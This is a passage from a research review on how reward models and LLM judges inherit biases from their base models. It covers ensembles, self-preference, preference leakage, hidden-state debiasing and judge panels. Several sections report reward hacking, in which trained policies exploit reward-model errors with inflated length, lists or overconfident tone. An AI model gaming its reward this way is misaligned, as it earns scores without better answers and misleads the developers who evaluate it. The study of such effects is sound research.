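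This makes it harder to invent criteria to defend a longer answer, but it wouldn't necessarily remove a preference for one value over another. In the example of the job abroad, a model that gives more weight to relationships could write "considers the effect on the family" as a criterion before seeing either answer. Its reasoning would be sincere and consistent, but the verdict would still follow from that preference. Written reasoning is most likely to help when there is something to check, such as a calculation or a citation. When both answers are acceptable, it may only spell out the model's existing preference.

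### Measuring the gap in both designs

To find out whether generative reward models inherit less than scalar ones, researchers would have to build a scalar and a generative version from each of two base models, train all four on the same preference pairs, and check whether the gap between the two families is smaller in the generative versions. None of the studies above has done this for values.

Scores from a scalar head and the probability of a letter are on different scales, so the test needs a measure that works for both. One option is to collect pairs of equally good answers, one stressing agency and the other communion, and count how often each reward model picks the agency answer. All the numbers in this table are invented.

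| Design | Llama base | Gemma base | Family gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Generative | 50% | 38% | 12 points |

With the generative design, the rate of favouring agency fell by 10 percentage points for both Llama (from 60% to 50%) and Gemma, so the inherited gap between them is unchanged. A researcher who tested only Llama would miss this and might conclude that the design had removed a leaning towards agency.

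The comparison would need answers presented in both orders, several random seeds, a suitable learning rate for each model and a large test set. With 1,000 independent pairs for each reward model, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 3 points, so even a drop from 12 points to 6 would be barely detectable. Training on preference datasets of several sizes would show whether one design needs less data to lose the gap, and testing the untrained prompted judges would show how large the gap was at the start.

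Testing the effect of written reasoning would require a third row, for generative models that reason before giving a verdict. Both families would have to train on examples of reasoning from the same source, preferably a model that belongs to neither. Even then, a smaller gap might only mean that both had learned the same teacher's values.

Razin and colleagues came close to this design. They crossed six base models from three families with different kinds of reward model, using the same data and three random seeds, but they measured accuracy rather than inheritance. If the trained models still exist, researchers could test them on the agency and communion pairs without training anything new.

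Zhou and colleagues measured susceptibility to cues and found sensitivities of 33.3% for their scalar model with the Qwen base, 31.2% for their scalar model with the Llama base, and 20.7% for their generative Qwen model. They report no generative Llama model trained on the same pairs, so the comparison lacks one of the four models it needs.

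## What happens to a model trained on scores with inherited flaws?

A policy trained on flawed scores tends to take on the flaws and sometimes exaggerate them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the average score of five reward models, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. The base model can contribute to such results through both the reward model and the policy's starting point.

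### Two routes into the policy

In the formula for the ideal policy, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/λ). For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the constant Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ).

The first factor is the starting model's leaning, and the second is the reward model's. Suppose the starting model answers "Freedom" three times as often as "Love" when asked for the greatest thing ever. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives each answer for three reward models and two values of λ.

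| Reward model | Freedom : Love, λ = 1 | Freedom : Love, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores "Freedom" 0.7 higher | 6 : 1 | 49 : 1 |
| Scores both the same | 3 : 1 | 3 : 1 |
| Scores "Love" 0.7 higher | 1.5 : 1 | 1 : 5.5 |

A reward model with no leaning leaves the starting model's leaning unchanged, whatever the value of λ. To remove that leaning, the reward model would have to favour "Love". If both models come from the same base, they are more likely to lean the same way, as in the first row.

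A smaller λ gives the reward model, including its flaws, more influence over the policy. Ray2333's Llama-based reward model scored "freedom" only 0.11 above "LOVE". With λ = 0.05, a setting from one of the experiments below, that gap would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by exp(2.2), or about 9. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy, and developers may rescale the scores first, so this is only a rough guide to the effect a small inherited difference could have.

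### Why a perfect reward model would not be enough

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, study the first factor on its own. They find that even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, a policy trained with the usual KL penalty generally won't give each answer as often as people prefer it.

The first row of the table shows why. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.7 means that people choose "Freedom" over "Love" about twice as often as the reverse, or 67% of the time. With λ = 1, the policy gives "Freedom" six times as often as "Love", or 86% of the time, and the difference comes entirely from the starting model. Lowering λ reduces the starting model's relative influence but exaggerates the majority's preference, to 49 to 1 in the example. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse",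 in which the policy almost never gives the minority's answer. With no penalty, the policy always gives the majority's answer, even when people are split 51–49.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. The new objective is the expected value of

r(x, y) − log π(y | x),

and its solution is π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. The starting model no longer appears in the formula, and the policy in the example would say "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", just as people prefer.

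Xiao and colleagues tested a version of the new objective limited to answers that resemble natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, it lowered the KL divergence between the policy and the preferences implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta.

This test uses the reward model itself as the standard. If the reward model has inherited a preference for "Freedom", the new method will reproduce it faithfully. Christian and colleagues likewise write that regularization (a penalty such as the KL term) addresses "only half the problem".

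Matching people's preferences also suits questions of taste or value better than questions of fact. Asked why the sky is blue, a policy trained this way would give the explanation about the sea as often as people prefer it.

### Reward models from five pretraining runs

The second factor is harder to study, because researchers have to vary the reward model's base while holding everything else fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues did this early on by pretraining five T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) on the same corpus. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of the corpus that each model saw.

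They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversation, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels on single statements instead of preference pairs.

The 25 reward models performed almost identically on familiar data. The largest ones picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when each reward model chose the best of 64 new summaries and the others scored its choice. The table gives the average scores for the largest models.

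| Summary | Scored by | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One drawn at random | Any reward model | 0.67 |
| Best of 64 | The reward model that chose it | 2.88 |
| Best of 64 | Others from the same pretraining run | 2.63 |
| Best of 64 | Others from different pretraining runs | 2.35 |

Reward models from the same pretraining run confirmed 89% of the apparent improvement, and those from other runs confirmed 76%. Two reward models from the same run chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs.

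This gap is inherited, so a developer who checks a policy with a second reward model from the same base will tend to get too favourable a result, even if the second model was trained separately. The gap comes only from chance variation between pretraining runs, whereas model families also differ in their text, architecture and later training.

As reinforcement learning changed the policy for Reddit summaries, the reward models increasingly disagreed on how to rank its outputs, especially when λ was small or the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Training had evidently moved the policy towards summaries whose high scores depended on the particular reward model in use.

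### What averaging reward models can fix

This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy's score rises because of errors in the reward model rather than better answers. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. If the members make different errors, the average should be more reliable than any one of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members all came from the same pretraining run and one whose members each came from a different run. The table shows the percentage of the time that the answer each selected beat an answer from the starting policy. These results are for the largest reward models, with each ensemble using a simple average of its members' scores.

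| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Ensemble, same pretraining run | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Ensemble, different pretraining runs | 90.0 | 81.6 |

Part of the gain comes from averaging, since some gain appears even when the members share a pretraining run. Using different pretraining runs added 2.7 points for summaries but only 1.1 for replies.

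A larger T5 reward model decided these wins. It was trained on the same preference data as the models under test, so it might have shared their errors. A second comparison therefore used a prompted judge, Google's PaLM 2, which had not seen those data. Single reward models again did worse than the ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of different pretraining runs remained for summaries but was not statistically significant for replies.

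During reinforcement learning, differences between pretraining runs mattered most when the reward models were small and the KL penalty was weak. The next table gives the larger T5 model's average score for policies trained with the smallest reward models to write helpful replies.

| Reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble, same pretraining run | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
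| Ensemble, different pretraining runs | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

At λ = 0.1, the policy stayed close to its starting point and the choice of reward hardly mattered. At λ = 0.025, the single reward models and the ensemble from one pretraining run led to much worse replies, while the more varied ensemble lost only part of its gain. With the largest reward models, scores from the T5 evaluator showed no such collapse, but win rates under the PaLM 2 judge still fell as policies moved further from their starting point. The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, which apparently caused it to miss some of the damage.

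### Errors that all the reward models share

Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models cannot remove an error that every model makes. Suppose five reward models each give a good answer 0.5. If they give a bad answer 2.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, the first model alone would choose the bad answer, but the bad answer's average score is only 0.4, so the ensemble chooses the good one. If all five score the bad answer at about 1.0, the ensemble also chooses the bad answer. A more cautious rule, which subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average, doesn't help here because the five scores hardly differ.

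Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind in policies trained on ensembles from different pretraining runs:

- On the conversation task, lists became far more common. About half of the answers contained one when the policy learned from the ensemble, and also when it learned from three of the five members individually.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
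- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which makes a factual error less likely but also leaves out information.

The researchers suggest that the members agree because of how far training moves the policy. Ensembles tend to disagree about inputs close to the boundary between good and bad answers, which is a useful warning. Far from the training data, all the members may extend the same pattern. For example, people slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and the policies ended up writing summaries that were much longer and copied much more than typical ones in the data.

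The lists are harder to explain this way. They made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labels gave no obvious reason to reward them. Lists may have occurred alongside something else that people liked, or the T5 models may have represented them as similar to good answers. The policy, a small PaLM 2 model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions, may also have produced lists readily from the start.

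The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because all five ensemble members had the same pretraining corpus and preference data. Researchers would have to change the corpus and the preference data separately to see when the lists disappear. The follow-up studies that Eisenstein and colleagues mention used low-rank adapters or averaged weights to build ensembles with less compute, but they varied only the fine-tuning.

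T5 is also an old model family, and the largest reward models here had only 3 billion parameters. Other researchers could repeat the work with the released T5 checkpoints, but they would need a similar set of newer models to measure how much the choice of pretraining run still matters.

### Does it help if the reward model and the policy are related?

The T5 results suggest choosing reward models with varied origins, but the newer *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with 17 different reward models and found that the ones most closely related to the policy worked best.

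Every policy started from the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. Most of the reward models came from Tülu 3 checkpoints, and three came from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table leaves out three reward models that were deliberately made bad. The best-of-16 selection column and the last column cover different sets of tasks, so their numbers are not comparable.

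| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base, prompts like those in policy training (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu base, other prompts (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best answers, yet they improved the policy least. Among reward models trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, one built from Llama Instruct brought the policy to a score of 56.4, while two built from Tülu brought it to 59.5 and 60.3. The base model was the only planned difference, so the choice of base model affected the policy as well as the reward model.

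However, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are built on the same pretrained model, so the experiment compares different kinds of later training and does not measure the effect of sharing a pretraining run.

The reason for the advantage is unclear. The Llama-based reward models ranked the starting policy's answers well in best-of-16 selection, so their disadvantage must arise as training changes the policy. The changed policy might produce answers that these reward models misjudge, although Malik and colleagues did not test this directly. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores, as well as on its accuracy. A slightly weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05) did not close the gap.

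The study used only one starting policy, so it can't rule out that reward models built from Llama Instruct are poor at guiding reinforcement learning whatever the policy. If a policy trained from Llama Instruct did better with a Llama-based reward model than with a Tülu-based one, that would be much stronger evidence that the relationship between the policy and the reward model matters.

### The cost of a shared blind spot

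A reward model may be biased toward answers from language models related to it. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or a close relative, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data.

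Scalar reward models can therefore inherit a form of the self-preference already found in LLM judges. Preference data also contributed. Reward models trained on Tülu's data, which include answers from Tülu itself, favoured Tülu's answers more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

This bias acts like an additional pull towards the starting model's style when the policy comes from the same base. It might make training more stable, which could partly explain the advantage that Malik and colleagues found, but it could also reward quirks the developer wants to remove. The nine tasks in their study would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because a policy can gain six points on benchmarks while its preference for freedom over love grows stronger.

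In this experiment, switching to the less closely related reward model would have lost the developer three to six points. That model would still have shared the policy's pretraining, along with any blind spots that came from it. Changing those blind spots requires a base model from another family. The reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 73.3 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the best Llama-based one of similar size, but Malik and colleagues left Qwen out of reinforcement learning because it tokenizes text differently from Tülu, which complicates the training code.

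Eisenstein and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 policy with T5 reward models, and its answers improved as long as the KL penalty was strong enough. They did not train a reward model from PaLM 2 for comparison, so their results can't show how much the mismatch between base models hurt the policy's answers.

### When the judge is related to the source of the training data

Developers often use a language model to write a policy's training data and an LLM judge to check the finished policy. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when these two models are related. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. On each set of answers, they trained a separate copy of the pretrained Mistral 7B and another of Qwen 2.5 14B. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against one another.

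The leakage score compares the win rates that two teachers give each other's students and their own. For each student, it takes the average of the two teachers' rates and calculates the percentage by which the student's own teacher exceeds that average. The score is the mean of the two students' percentages. For example, if GPT-4o gives its own student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 12 points higher, which is 24% of the average.

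For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% respectively.

These scores don't reveal which teacher is biased. When a judge compares two students, one student's loss is the other's win, so both halves of the score always reflect the same disagreement between the judges. Both large scores involve Gemini, so its judging may account for most of the effect. Alternatively, each teacher may favour its own student, with GPT-4o and Llama having similar tastes.

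Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Closely related versions, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| More distant versions, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

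The second row shows that the bias can pass through two generations of training almost undiminished. One student model learned from GPT-4o or Gemini, and a second student was then trained on the first student's answers. The original teacher still favoured the second student. The last two rows suggest that a shared developer matters much less than direct training on the judge's answers, though the older judges may also be less sensitive to differences between answers.

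Much of the bias seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. But for Llama and Gemini, neither change brought the score below 14%. The teacher models could not reliably recognize their own students' answers when asked, but a small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time. A judge may therefore respond to traces of its own style without being able to identify them.

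The leakage score fell to 5.2% in a variant where the students first learned from answers written by people, and the teachers only labelled which of two answers was better. The students then learned from these labels through direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At least in this experiment, training on a teacher's answers therefore transmitted much more of its preferences than training on its labels did.

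This study didn't train any policy on a reward model's scores, so its results don't measure how inherited flaws spread through reinforcement learning. They do show how such flaws can go unnoticed. If the same model writes the training answers and grades the trained policy, a flaw in that model's preferences can raise the policy's scores.

### Which links have researchers measured together?

A study can trace an inherited flaw from the base model to the trained policy only if it varies the reward model's base, trains policies on the resulting scores, and measures the flaw in those policies. The table compares the main studies on these three points.

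| Study | What varied in the reward model's base | Trained a policy on the scores? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Model family | No | Agency and communion in the scores |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining seed | Yes | Quality, length, copying and lists |
| Malik and colleagues | Training after pretraining | Yes | Benchmark performance |
| Murthy and colleagues | Nothing | Yes, in some runs | Honesty and kindness |

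The experiments with T5 and Tülu follow the effect from base model to reward model to trained policy, but they measure the quality of answers rather than values. For agency and communion, the effect on the policy is an inference from the reward models' highest-scoring words, because Christian and colleagues report no policy trained on those reward models.

Murthy and colleagues' PPO policies became alike after learning from a single reward model, which hints that the reward can outweigh the starting model. But the study did not include a second reward model from another base.

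The missing experiment would start one policy from Llama and one from Gemma, and train each twice, once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one. The formula's two factors add on a logarithmic scale, so if training came close to the ideal policy, changing the reward model would shift both policies by the same amount on that scale and leave the original distance between them unchanged.

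Researchers could start with the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that Christian and colleagues have published. They would still have to deal with the two families' different tokens and put both sets of scores on a common scale, since otherwise the same λ would restrain one policy more than the other.

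## What can developers do about inherited flaws?

Developers can look for inherited flaws before a policy learns from them, correct the finished reward model, add other evaluators, or change what the base model learns. They can also add preference data, though this closed the value gap between some base models but not others. Most tests of the other remedies concern familiar biases, such as a preference for long answers, and often nobody knows whether those biases came from the base model.

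### Comparing base models before choosing one

Developers can audit for inherited flaws by adapting the controlled runs by Christian and colleagues. A developer who plans to build a reward model from Llama would also train one from Gemma, with the same preference pairs and settings, and examine where the two disagree. Repeating each run with a few random seeds shows how much disagreement arises by chance, and only disagreement beyond that level is inherited.

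Developers can start by searching the whole vocabulary, then test pairs of longer answers that are both acceptable. People can then read the pairs for which the results differ most between base models and decide whether the difference matters.

Benchmark scores can't replace this comparison. If two reward models each get 90% of 1,000 pairs right, they may fail on the same 100 pairs, or on completely different ones and so disagree on 200. Even if they agreed on all 1,000 pairs, they could still rank "freedom" and "love" in opposite orders, because such a benchmark doesn't test that ranking.

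Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank all answers identically and still train different policies, because the size of the score gaps matters too. Suppose one reward model scores "Freedom" 0.7 above "Love" and another scores it 2.1 above. With λ = 1, the first doubles the ratio of "Freedom" to "Love" in the ideal policy, while the second multiplies it by about 8.

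Released reward models do differ this much in scale. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score gap between better and worse answers on RewardBench 2 was 10.7 for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built from Qwen3 8B, but 2.8 for a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The audit requires at least one extra training run per base model. It can't reveal a flaw that all the base models share, and when two models give different results, it doesn't show which is correct.

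*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases in prompted judges that nobody has listed yet. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add a known bias, such as extra length. The judge then picks an answer and explains its choice. If it picks the wrong one, it has to defend that choice in more detail, and the teacher checks these explanations for signs of other biases. A candidate bias is kept if adding it to wrong answers raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers.

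The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges. One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. On average, the biases it found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised that judge's error rate from 41.7% to 52.5%. The search keeps any bias that increases errors, even slightly, so some entries may be noise. Lai and colleagues used only small open models as judges because the full search would have cost too much with commercial ones. The search doesn't show where a bias comes from, but a developer could run it on judges from several families to see which biases vary by family.

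### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues tried to correct five released reward models without retraining them. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two are the Allen Institute's Llama-based model and OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa-based model.

To correct for length, they first collect the hidden states at the end of long correct answers and of short correct answers to the same questions. They subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then remove the part of every hidden state that lies along p:

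h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p,

where α sets the strength and is usually 1. With a linear head, this has the same effect as replacing the weights w with w − α · (w · p) · p. The correction therefore changes how the head reads the hidden states and leaves the language model underneath untouched.

In the earlier example, the reward model from base A had weights of (2, 1) for clarity and warmth. The correction works if p captures only warmth, as (0, 1) does. It changes the weights to (2, 0), so warmth no longer affects the score. But if the warm examples were also clearer than the cold ones, p might point along (2, 1). The correction would then change the weights to (0, 0) and give every answer the same score.

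For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school math problems from about 170 words to about 480. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
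| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |

The four newer models penalize length, probably because their developers chose preference data to discourage long answers and overcorrected. The base model seems to affect the size of the penalty, since Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models lost 14 points with Qwen but only 7.5 with Llama. The correction clearly helped three of the newer models, but the gain for Skywork's Llama-based model was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model did well on long solutions only because it favored length, and its accuracy fell to chance once that bias was removed.

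The same method reduced a bias against uncertainty. When a correct answer opened with an admission of doubt, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. After the correction, accuracy changed by no more than 4 points for any model. But the correction also weakened a reasonable preference for plain correct answers over hedged ones. On a broad knowledge test, Skywork's Qwen3 8B model showed this preference in 99.8% of the cases it could judge correctly before the correction, and in 69.6% after it.

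Position bias was harder to remove. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, but it can still show position bias when the user's question contains a list of options. All five models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain positions. In the multiple-choice test, the correction significantly reduced this variation for three of them.

The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models accepted it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement lowered this rate in many tests, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correct suggestion when they had been wrong. On one set of reasoning tasks, Skywork's Qwen3 8B model's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while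 its acceptance of correct ones fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

The researchers also found that the scores favour the styles of particular language models, and they conclude that a simple correction of this kind can't remove that bias. They measured how predictable each text was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The correlations were almost the same for Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models, at 0.25 with the Llama base and 0.24 with the Qwen base. For text typical of Llama 3.1 8B, they were 0.19 and 0.17. Since the two Skywork models were trained on the same preference data, the data probably account for more of this bias than the base models do.

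The correction takes almost no computing time, and most of the directions needed only about 500 questions per dataset. Removing length, position or uncertainty changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one percentage point, with the largest drop from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on math problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from the weak DeBERTa model.

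Developers have to tune the correction for each reward model, because a setting that works with one base model can destroy useful information in another. In one test, the researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and checked how well the rating a reward model preferred correlated with its accuracy. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. At half strength, it did not harm the Llama-based model.

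Fein and colleagues did not try to remove a preference for agency or communion. Word lists could supply examples for finding a direction that represents this preference, but the direction might also capture other differences between the two groups of words, such as how common they are.

### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one bias can lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scores from Skywork's Llama-based reward model, minus a penalty for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy dropped on open-ended factual questions and held steady on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

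Length and confidence tend to accompany good answers, so removing the reward for one can push a policy toward the other. This experiment changed the score directly, whereas Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the hidden states, so it doesn't show that their method has the same side effect. But the evidence for their method has the same gap. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the difference appears only in the answers that the new policy produces. They examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported the necessary evidence.

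They recommend testing a correction on at least two policies, through training or best-of-n selection, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy. For inherited values, a developer could also report changes in agency and communion. Testing on policies takes much more compute than running a benchmark, but reward models are meant for training policies anyway.

### How much does a panel of judges add?

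If each judge has its own flaws, combining judges from different families should correct for them. Verga and colleagues proposed such panels in 2024 and, according to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), found that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli then tested how independent the members of such a panel are.

Nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with the majority. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With the formula for the number of independent opinions, which also gave the figure for the ten judges studied by Hossain and colleagues,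 the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. The table applies the formula to panels of other sizes, and to a panel whose errors are only half as correlated.

| Judges in the panel | Worth, at a correlation of 0.39 | Worth, at a correlation of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

At the higher correlation of 0.39, expanding a panel from nine judges to a hundred adds about a third of an independent opinion. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent opinions. Halving the correlation helps a nine-judge panel far more than adding any number of judges.

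The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of them too, but the judges' errors were no less correlated on RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut.

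Kohli sees no contradiction with the earlier work, because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best. A developer without human labels can't tell which judge is best, and the best one differed between datasets, so a panel still gives some protection against picking a bad judge.

Choosing judges from different families did little to make their errors independent. Errors were correlated at about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. Family mattered noticeably on one of their datasets, but even there the ten judges were equivalent to only 3.4 independent ones. In Kohli's test, asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the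 panel's equivalent number of independent judges, from 2.2 to 1.9.

Family diversity is more useful against family preference. Awuni and colleagues found that the composition of a panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced between four families. But balance only partly cancels the preference. Suppose the Qwen judge gives its own family a bonus of 6.5 points and the Llama judge gives its family 1 point, roughly as the earlier figures imply. Averaged over four judges, Qwen's answers would still gain about 1.4 undeserved points against Llama's, and 1.6 against those of a family with no judge on the panel. Developers could leave out both families' judges whenever their answers compete, but this would make the panel smaller.

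The judges on a panel may also differ in values. If some lean towards agency and others towards communion, their average score will fall somewhere in between, depending on how many of each the developer happened to include.

### Better instructions for judges

The easiest remedy for a flawed judge is to change its prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies, including a plain baseline, on five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The most successful strategy gave the judge a list of criteria, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts conflicted, the comparison counted as a tie.

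On 400 comparisons with human labels, this strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. The strategy doubles the number of calls to the judge, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it cost only about a tenth of a cent per comparison, a fifteenth of the price with Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the improvement may come from the judges calling more ties where people also saw a tie, rather than from removing a bias.

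Soumik also measured biases with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings, lists or bold text to the same content in plain prose. In a small check with 30 such pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Position bias was negligible, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. The result doesn't rule out the strong position effects that other researchers found when the two answers differed.

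Detailed criteria may not prevent self-preference, even though they leave the judge less room for taste. Ansari and colleagues summarize a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues, which tested criteria with yes-or-no answers and found that self-preference persisted even when the criteria were fully objective. Ansari and colleagues also found that a list of medical criteria made little difference. One likely reason is that the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and it may overlook an error that it would make itself.

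### Changing the base model's own training

Christian and colleagues conclude that safety work should begin at pretraining. They cite 2025 studies by Maini and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that pretraining choices affect whether language models become misaligned. Christian and colleagues didn't test whether different pretraining data would produce a reward model with different values, because their reward models all start from released versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

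Filtering may also affect reward models differently from policies. A policy that has seen little harmful text may be less able to produce it, but a reward model has to recognize a harmful answer to give it a low score. In the earlier example, filtering could push an attribute towards scale 0, leaving the head with nothing to penalize. Developers could then build the policy from a filtered model and the reward model from an unfiltered one, although policies in the RewardBench 2 experiments learned best from closely related reward models.

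To test directly whether filtering or rewriting pretraining data changes a reward model's scores, developers could pretrain two small models, one on the original corpus and one on the altered version, and give both the same instruction tuning. They could then train a reward model from each on identical preference pairs, compare the scores, and check whether altering the data reduces accuracy on harmful answers. Testing only the language models wouldn't be enough, since Itzhak and colleagues found biases that were barely visible after pretraining and emerged with instruction tuning.

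Most developers who build reward models can't afford to pretrain a base model, so they can only change it by choosing another released one. They can compare candidates before any preference training by checking the probabilities each gives to value words, because the gap between Llama and Gemma was already visible in those probabilities.

### Reasons to keep some of the inheritance

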